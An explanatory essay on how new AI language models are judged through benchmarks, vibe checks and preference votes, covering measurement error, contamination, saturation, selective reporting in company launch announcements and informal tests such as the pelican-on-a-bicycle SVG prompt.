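# Vibes and benchmarks: how new AI models are judged, and what each supports about progress

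## What a benchmark, a vibe check and a preference vote are

AI companies now release new large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, every few weeks. People who use, buy, regulate or study these models want to know whether each new one is a real advance, and they rely mostly on three kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models. A vibe check is an informal judgement that someone forms by using a model, with their own prompts and standards. A preference vote is a person's choice between two models' answers to the same prompt, usually without knowing which model wrote which.

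GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, received both a benchmark score and a vibe check. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate ordinary computer software, compared with 65.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter Every tried Astra on its own work and published a "Vibe Check" titled *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. Its reviewers kept some of the writing and designs Astra produced, but they found that Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 did better on the complicated apps they tested and that Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements. The best-known site for preference votes is Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and pick one. The site ranks the models based on these votes.

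Laboratories lead with benchmarks when they release a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as central to both the marketing of new models and regulation. The European Union's AI Act uses them to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Laboratories also publish impressions. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 included feedback from customers who had run their own tests. Independent testers repeat the benchmarks. For instance, the research organisation Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some tests and publishes logs of the individual answers for most of them. Commentators mostly do vibe checks. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted Astra's near-perfect mathematics scores but said its writers were not qualified to discuss the scientific ones. They gave the model every practical task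 they could think of.

Ordinary users do the same on a smaller scale. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI daily, so the figures describe enthusiasts. Among them, 92% judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by fit with their way of working, so vibe checks cover more than tone and charm, contrary to a common view. Under the paper's definition, vibe-testing is distinctive because the tester adapts both the input and the criteria. If one person wants a technical idea explained through cooking and another wants a broken program repaired, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same two models and both be right.

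### From task to percentage

A benchmark fixes what a vibe check leaves open, though less completely than a single percentage suggests. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks. An evaluator adds a standard instruction to each question and sends it to the model. A few lines of code, called the grader, then look for a letter in the reply and mark it right or wrong. The score is the share of right answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four code libraries used for this test and found that they differed in the instruction, the settings or both. The grader can also affect the score. An older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the grader gives no credit for answers in the wrong format.

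Agentic benchmarks add more parts to the test. The model works through many steps, running programs and reading the results, and it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies its tools, prompts and memory and limits its steps or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, works this way, and its grader runs tests on the code the model has written. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved scores on it by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

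Hardware can also affect a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous settings. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely moved. Beyond that, the model solved tasks it had failed before, because it could install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, grader and machine. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch could only attribute the gap to differences in settings, since evaluators often do not publish theirs.

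### How precise the percentage is

Suppose that nobody disputes the setup. The score still depends on which tasks happened to go into the benchmark, and another set of equally good tasks would have given a slightly different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error, meaning the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, is

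√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the data, extends 1.96 standard errors (about 3.5 points) each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

A rival model scores 82% on a benchmark of the same size. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The plausible range for the two-point lead therefore runs from roughly 3 points behind to 7 points ahead, so the two published percentages alone don't show which model is better.

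A comparison task by task does better. If both models attempted the same 500 tasks, an unusually easy selection helped both, and that part of the luck cancels. Only the tasks on which they disagree carry information about the gap. Write d for the share of tasks that exactly one of the models solved, and g for the gap; the standard error of the gap is then √((d − g²)/n). The same two scores, 80% and 82%, can hide very different situations:

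| Tasks only the 82% model solved | Tasks only the 80% model solved | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2.5 points | −2.9 to +6.9 |
| 45 | 35 | 1.8 points | −1.5 to +5.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.7 points | +0.5 to +3.5 |

In the top row, the models' successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the models agree almost everywhere, and the two-point lead is probably real. The middle row is the usual case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the error of a paired difference is typically about as large as the error of one model's score. So a two-point lead on 500 tasks usually remains unproven even after pairing.

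A model may answer differently when asked the same question twice, so averaging over many attempts also helps. This removes the noise from varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The other remedy is to use more questions. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five.

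Real errors are often larger than the formula gives. Benchmarks often contain related questions, such as one problem in ten languages, which provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Correcting for this tripled the standard error in one of Miller's examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate their errors by 40 to 60%. Differences in hardware add further error, so Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agentic benchmarks until the testers have matched their setups. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

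### Whether the score means what it should

More questions and more runs make a benchmark score more precise, but they don't ensure that the benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Validity can fail between the phenomenon and the task, or between the task and the metric. For example, a benchmark that takes its questions from an exam without calculators contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and a high score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

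Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident, because laboratories train on enormous quantities of web text and popular benchmarks circulate online. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of contamination. The standard precaution is a held-out test, whose makers keep the questions from model developers and the public.

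Even when a test is held out, developers still have an incentive to aim at the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The more general form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. McIntyre (2000) traces this form to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with audits of British universities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways this happens to AI benchmarks: training on data that includes the test items, selective reporting of results, and tuning a model towards the preferences of its raters. The last applies fully to preference votes. The same effect can also occur slowly without any trickery, as developers keep the methods that raise a popular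 score and drop the others, until after some years the surviving methods suit that benchmark particularly well.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That count depends on a deliberately wide margin of error, which treats a 500-task test as if it had about 22 tasks. With the ordinary margin, most benchmarks changed category, but their order stayed much the same. Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation. Saturation is not always a defect, because on a valid test it may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

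Near the top of the scale, a score also becomes a poor guide to a model's ability, because many different levels of ability fit into the last few points. This happens even though the percentage itself becomes more precise. By the formula above, the standard error on 500 tasks shrinks from 2.2 points at a score of 50% to 1.0 at 95%. A toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the problem with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's index of general capability. A score of 50% fixes a model's place on the index to within 0.75 units, compared with 4 units for a score of 95%. These figures depend on a much simplified curve, as the post warns, but any test with a ceiling has this problem.

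### Three kinds of claim

People arguing about a new model often switch between claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that one model is better than another. A benchmark can support this for the kind of tasks it tests, if both models were given the same tasks under the same conditions and the gap between their scores is larger than the measurement error. In a preference vote, people compare the models directly and judge them by their own tastes. A vibe check can settle which model is better for one person's work.

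First place on a leaderboard does not show that a model can do a given job, because the best of several models may still fail at it. To show that, the benchmark's tasks must resemble the job, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The model must also be reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently when given the same or a similar task again. A model could average 80% by always solving the same 400 of the 500 tasks and never the rest, or by having an 80% chance of solving each one. Users can learn which tasks to give the first model, but the second would complete five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time.

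The claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down is the hardest to support, because it needs comparable measurements over a long period and a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of progress. Percentage scores don't provide such a scale. When a model family moves from 50% to 60%, it gains ten points and removes a fifth of its failures, while a move from 90% to 95% gains five points but removes half. Which step is larger depends on whether one counts points or the share of failures removed. Near the ceiling, scores must also flatten even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

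## What companies report when they launch a model

Companies choose which benchmarks to mention when they launch a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded these choices for 2025. They selected 11 prominent developers, four Chinese and seven American or European, and manually collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases, 231 benchmarks in all. They left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many models, because they wanted to see what companies tell the general public.

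Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Among the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked at companies and 39.0% at universities. The company share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5% for those that Western developers cited. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 tests that they had written or co-written. Baack and colleagues see a move away from independent tests, but one year of announcements isn't enough to establish a trend. Companies may be most likely to cite their own benchmarks while those are new, and older benchmarks still in use in 2025 have usually had time to be adopted by several companies.

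Developers also disagreed about what the same test measured. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it, a set of programming problems, as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI listed it first under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements mainly as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress and position themselves in the market. The widely shared benchmarks only partly fit this description. The most popular one, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. About three quarters cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The figure of 63.2% therefore makes the field look more fragmented than it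 is, because it counts a test that appeared once the same as AIME 2025. Still, the common core is small. The tenth most cited benchmark appeared in 24.5% of releases and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two releases picked at random would both report AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

The inconsistent labels matter less for comparison, since a LiveCodeBench score is the same under any heading. Known faults are more serious, and they don't seem to deter companies from using a test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's citations of the exam came after the report. The "narrative" description thus fits how companies select and present tests, but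 the scores can be accurate even when the presentation is flattering.

### Whether the numbers are inflated

Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with scores from its own runs. It used one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's figure (%) | Epoch AI's figure (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
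| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison is good evidence against large inflation but weak evidence against small inflation. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Part of that margin comes from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones.

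Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Of the other seven figures, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. This could be chance, but it could also be because developers chose slightly favourable settings. Larger discrepancies do occur, such as the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anyone can run GPQA Diamond, so exaggerated scores on it are easy to catch. Outsiders can't check a company's internal benchmarks this way.

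How much the settings matter depends on the test. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of answers). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The effects are larger on agentic tests, where both the scaffold and the programming interface used to reach the model can change the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's.

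Testers of agents can therefore reasonably put every model in the same simple scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer, or use each company's own product, which shows more of what the model can do. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. The best-known score from the launch of GPT-6 Astra depended on the choice of scaffold.

### Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3

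OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its opening claims included scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a wasteful solution earns less than an efficient one. The foundation tested Astra itself on games that it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which the foundation calls harnesses:

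| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% (about $26,000) | 98.6% (about $17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% (about $37,000) | 98.4% (about $18,000) |
| High | 54.8% (about $41,000) | 99.9% (about $19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% (about $48,000) | 98.4% (about $19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% (about $38,000) | 98.0% (about $21,000) |
| None | 35.2% (about $50,000) | 96.7% (about $23,000) |

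The adapter mattered more than the reasoning setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. ARC Prize's policy is to test each setup with a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores mean little.

The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. OpenAI had studied this in July with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed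 both settings by keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argued that its products, ChatGPT and Codex, use both settings, so a test without them underrates its models. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered the differences acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

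By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result, but OpenAI's comparison with other models was misleading. Its table put the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings, but not that the other models had run without them. The table had no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the rivals closest to Astra. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out both harness figures and the missing Fable 5 result in a blog post about the launch, so careful readers could find the problem, but many others missed it. The technology site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without explaining the difference.

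The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. Astra's score is about twice Opus 5's, but the test conditions were not quite equal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had only a short time to test that model and ran it only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, though the two companies may mean different things by that label. A better harness can also raise rivals' scores. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

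ARC Prize was enthusiastic about Astra but claimed less for it than OpenAI did in its marketing. It called the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and the foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. But it said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the real world. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies, and OpenAI quoted its president in the launch post. However, ARC Prize discloses its donors, and it published the less flattering score on the day of the launch.

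Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. Within about ten weeks of Astra's launch, the leading models scored so close to 100% that the benchmark could do little to distinguish them.

### The rest of the announcement

OpenAI's footnotes describe unequal conditions in several other comparisons. Every score was the highest a model had reached at any effort level. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models, though it said this made little difference. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Astra received an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary complexity and unrelated changes. OpenAI based the instruction on a similar message in Codex and said it had not optimised the instruction for the test. Astra beat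 Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points on one version of FrontierCode and 2.4 on the other, margins small enough for the instruction to matter.

Fable 5.1 had a score in only 17 of the 40 rows in OpenAI's tables, partly because Anthropic had released it just two days before Astra. The Fable models also refused most questions in three of the biology and chemistry tests. The tables did show that Astra lost on some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI left that result out of its opening claims, so the selection that Baack and colleagues describe can also happen within a single announcement.

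Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for the magazine Fortune and found that five metrics had changed within hours of publication. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination (how often the model makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the FrontierMath test dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and is 87.8% again in a later version of the post. Not every change favoured OpenAI, as two Claude models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark.

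OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal, but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They said companies can rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

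The archived copies alone don't show which explanation is right. A change of 2.2 points is within the variation that OpenAI described, but it halved the reported hallucination rate. Readers couldn't calculate a confidence interval for it because, as Reuel and Hardy noted, OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Another change, to the ARC-AGI-3 score, was probably innocent. The draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI probably replaced the first with the second, in line with its policy of reporting the best score at any effort.

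### What early testers found

Some reviewers used Astra before its release and published their reviews the day it came out. Reviewers at Latent Space had run more than 20 billion tokens through it and called it a fully capable AI engineer. In their tests, it chose and trained models, labelled data, found faults in running systems and supervised other agents. They also used it to replace four paid software services.

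They estimated that one agent costs about $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens per second at $50 per million tokens. They often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. The comparison with a junior engineer's wage therefore depends on how many agents a job needs.

Their review is good evidence that Astra could do this kind of work for experienced users with generous access, but much weaker evidence that it was better than its rivals. The writers were doing similar work with Fable and xAI's Grok and expected their findings to apply to those models as well. They wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been "most generous with trial limits". A company can therefore influence which model gets a detailed review without influencing what the reviewer thinks of it.

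The newsletter Every compared Astra with Fable 5.1 in its review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. Its staff recommended Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but kept Fable for complicated apps. Astra wrote the first draft of the review in one attempt, and the company's head, Dan Shipper, thought his colleague Katie Parrott had written it. When another colleague had Astra build a virtual island, it added a guided-breathing exercise he hadn't asked for.

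In OpenAI's figures, by contrast, Astra beat Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests for which the company listed both models' scores. These results are compatible because a model can pass more of a benchmark's tests and still produce an app with features nobody wanted, which Every's testers penalized. Astra's extra instruction on FrontierCode warned against a related habit, so that benchmark may have shown less of the problem than users would see without the instruction.

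Three days after the launch, Kate Lee of the newsletter Every reported that its team had compared the two models' work side by side and disagreed about which was better. They disagreed partly about what to value. A more attractive app could lose to one that needed fewer clicks, and the better draft could come from the model that was harder to steer.

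## How people test a new model by hand

Every's staff judged Astra on their own work, and most enthusiasts test new models the same way. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, the most common methods were trying a task from one's own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Some volunteers also gave deliberately vague instructions, repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed, or kept a favourite prompt for every new release.

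In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes giving an agent the same problem he is solving himself. He loses little time if the agent fails, and if it succeeds, he gets a second opinion or learns of something he missed. The task is realistic, and doing the work himself lets him judge the agent's solution, but it also makes the method slow. He needed about three months to conclude that GPT-5, which was poorly received at launch, was very strong at agentic coding.

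Trick questions are much quicker. A tester might say that they put a ball in a box and the box in their pocket, then ask where the ball is. Goedecke notes that current models are too good for such simple puzzles. Harder puzzles reveal less, because strong models sometimes fail a particular one for no clear reason.

People tend to keep trick questions that earlier models got wrong, which also biases the comparison in favor of new models. Suppose an old and a new model each solve 80% of all such puzzles but fail on different ones. If the test contains only the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one looks much better, even though they are equally accurate overall.

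### The pelican on a bicycle

The best-known hand-made test is Simon Willison's prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image file that describes shapes and their positions as text, so a language model can write one like any other code. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Willison says he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such files existed for a model to have learned from. He began with 16 models and has since tried nearly every major release.

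Judging the drawings takes no expertise, because anyone can spot a misshapen bicycle frame or a pelican with both legs on the same side of the bicycle. The test has no obvious connection to most of what people use models for, and Willison meant it partly as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. Even so, for about 18 months, the models that drew better pelicans were mostly also more useful.

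That link failed to hold in April 2026, when Willison compared Anthropic's new flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, with a compressed 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba. Opus got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison briefly suspected Alibaba of training for the test, so he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. He again preferred the small model's drawing, but he very much doubted that the small model was more useful than Opus. In a talk the next month, which he published as *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he said the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

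The pelican test could still separate some models. Willison's *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort and for less than 10 cents, drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any effort level. This agrees with the benchmarks on which Astra beat Sol. But the grid shows only one drawing per setting, and the judge knew which model had made each one, so luck or expectation could have affected the verdict.

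### What fame does to a test

AI companies know about the pelican-on-a-bicycle test. In February 2026 Jeff Dean of Google posted an animated pelican, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. Willison found a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's video about Astra for developers (*161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*). Google promoted Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which a pelican cycles around the company's campus.

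People often ask Willison whether companies train their models on his prompt for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. His *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) quotes a denial from an OpenAI employee and argues that a company that did so would get caught, because he would also try other animals on other vehicles and see that those drawings were much worse.

Dylan Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 images. Another language model rated the animal, vehicle and action in each image from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, Castillo also estimated whether any company's model drew them better than expected, given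 the difficulty of each combination and the company's overall performance. The largest advantage on a pelican riding a bicycle was 0.35 points, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which could have been due to chance.

The result is evidence against blatant training by one company, but only weak evidence against anything subtler. The confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points each way on average, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. The adjusted estimates also compared each company with the average of the seven. If all of them had trained on pelicans equally, the method would have attributed the improvement to the drawing being easier.

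Castillo acknowledges that his test can't detect whether a company has trained its model to draw SVGs well in general. According to Willison, Google's staff have invested in doing that. This isn't cheating, and it benefits people who need illustrations, but it makes a good pelican from a Google model weaker evidence of the model's other abilities than it would have been in 2024.

Testers respond by varying or replacing the prompt. In *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*, Willison describes how Tom Gally ran 30 similar prompts, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, on nine models. Willison now also asks for an animation, based on real map data, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. A secret prompt is harder to train for, but other people can't repeat the test until its owner publishes the prompt.

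### Interviewing a model

One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, begins with similar habits. Mollick asks image and video models for an otter on a plane and language models for the control panel of a future starship. He also sets small writing exercises, including one in which a character with 47 words left of a lifetime's allowance holds their newborn child. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost count. GPT-5 kept count, but its complex metaphors somewhat weakened the story.

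Mollick thinks such tests are enough for an individual but not for an organisation that will use a model for thousands of tasks. He recommends that the organisation run something closer to a job interview, in which it writes realistic tasks from its own work, runs each several times on several models, and has experts assess the results. As an example of good practice, he cites an OpenAI study in which the experts didn't know whether a person or a model had done the work.

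Mollick also wanted to learn how models judge uncertain questions, so he invented GuacaDrone, a dubious company that delivers guacamole by drone. He asked each model ten times to rate the company's viability from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot liked the idea, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were more sceptical. Mollick would have given it 2 at most.

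The repeated ratings show that the differences were not accidents of a single answer. But all ten ratings concerned the same pitch, so they don't show that Grok is generally more optimistic about business. Testing that would take many pitches, for the same reason a benchmark needs many questions. Finding out which model gives the best advice would also take pitches with known outcomes, since Mollick's own rating is only another opinion.

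### The same models, judged for different users

To study vibe checks systematically, Itzhak and colleagues ran a survey, whose respondents were nearly all technical users, and collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each comparison had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgement. The researchers used language models to extract the individual tests, then checked the results. They chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of vibe check exist but not how common each kind is.

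They derived the two parts of their definition, the input and the criteria, from these sources. They list seven ways in which the input varies, including the type of task, the amount of context and how much the prompt leaves unstated. They also list eleven criteria for the output, such as correctness, clarity, mental effort for the reader and how human the answer sounds.

They then automated the process for short programming problems. They described four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of priorities. The beginner cared most about clarity and a human tone, while the advanced developer cared most about fit with existing work. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it. A control version changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

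Other language models then compared two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise the user's priorities decided. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from the same company, GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons on 100 problems:

| User | Original prompt | Control rewrite | Personalised prompt |
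|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The beginner's row shows the effect of the prompt. The judges applied the beginner's priorities in all three columns, so only the wording of the problem changed. When the prompt contained only the problem, GPT-5.1 often wrote a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its answer like a tutor, which suited a beginner better. Once the prompt made clear who was asking, GPT-5.1's answers suited a beginner too. The control rewrite left the result almost unchanged, so rewording alone doesn't explain the shift. Adding a word or two, as in "Write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's share to 16%.

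The column for original prompts shows the effect of the criteria, because the problems were the same for everyone. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Both models solved about 94% of these problems, so a benchmark that counted only correct solutions would have found almost no difference between them.

The figures depend on which models judge. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges of their own comparison. With only the independent judge, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner still rose from 7% to 72%, but its share for the advanced developer fell to 40% on personalised prompts, which changed the winner. When a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, its share for the beginner rose only from 4% to 40%. Personalisation helped GPT-5.1 with beginners in every version, but whether it became the preferred model depended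 on the setup. For two Qwen models of different sizes, personalisation made no difference to the beginner's result.

Six graduate students checked the model judges' decisions on 32 pairs of answers, none of which involved GPT-OSS-20B. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. On the eight personalised ones, they agreed with the model judges only half the time and with each other 40% of the time. The longer answers were tiring to compare, and some students admitted to skimming. The researchers call the check inconclusive for the personalised prompts, which are the ones that produced the reversal. The study is therefore stronger evidence that prompts and priorities can change a verdict than that real beginners would prefer GPT-5.1.

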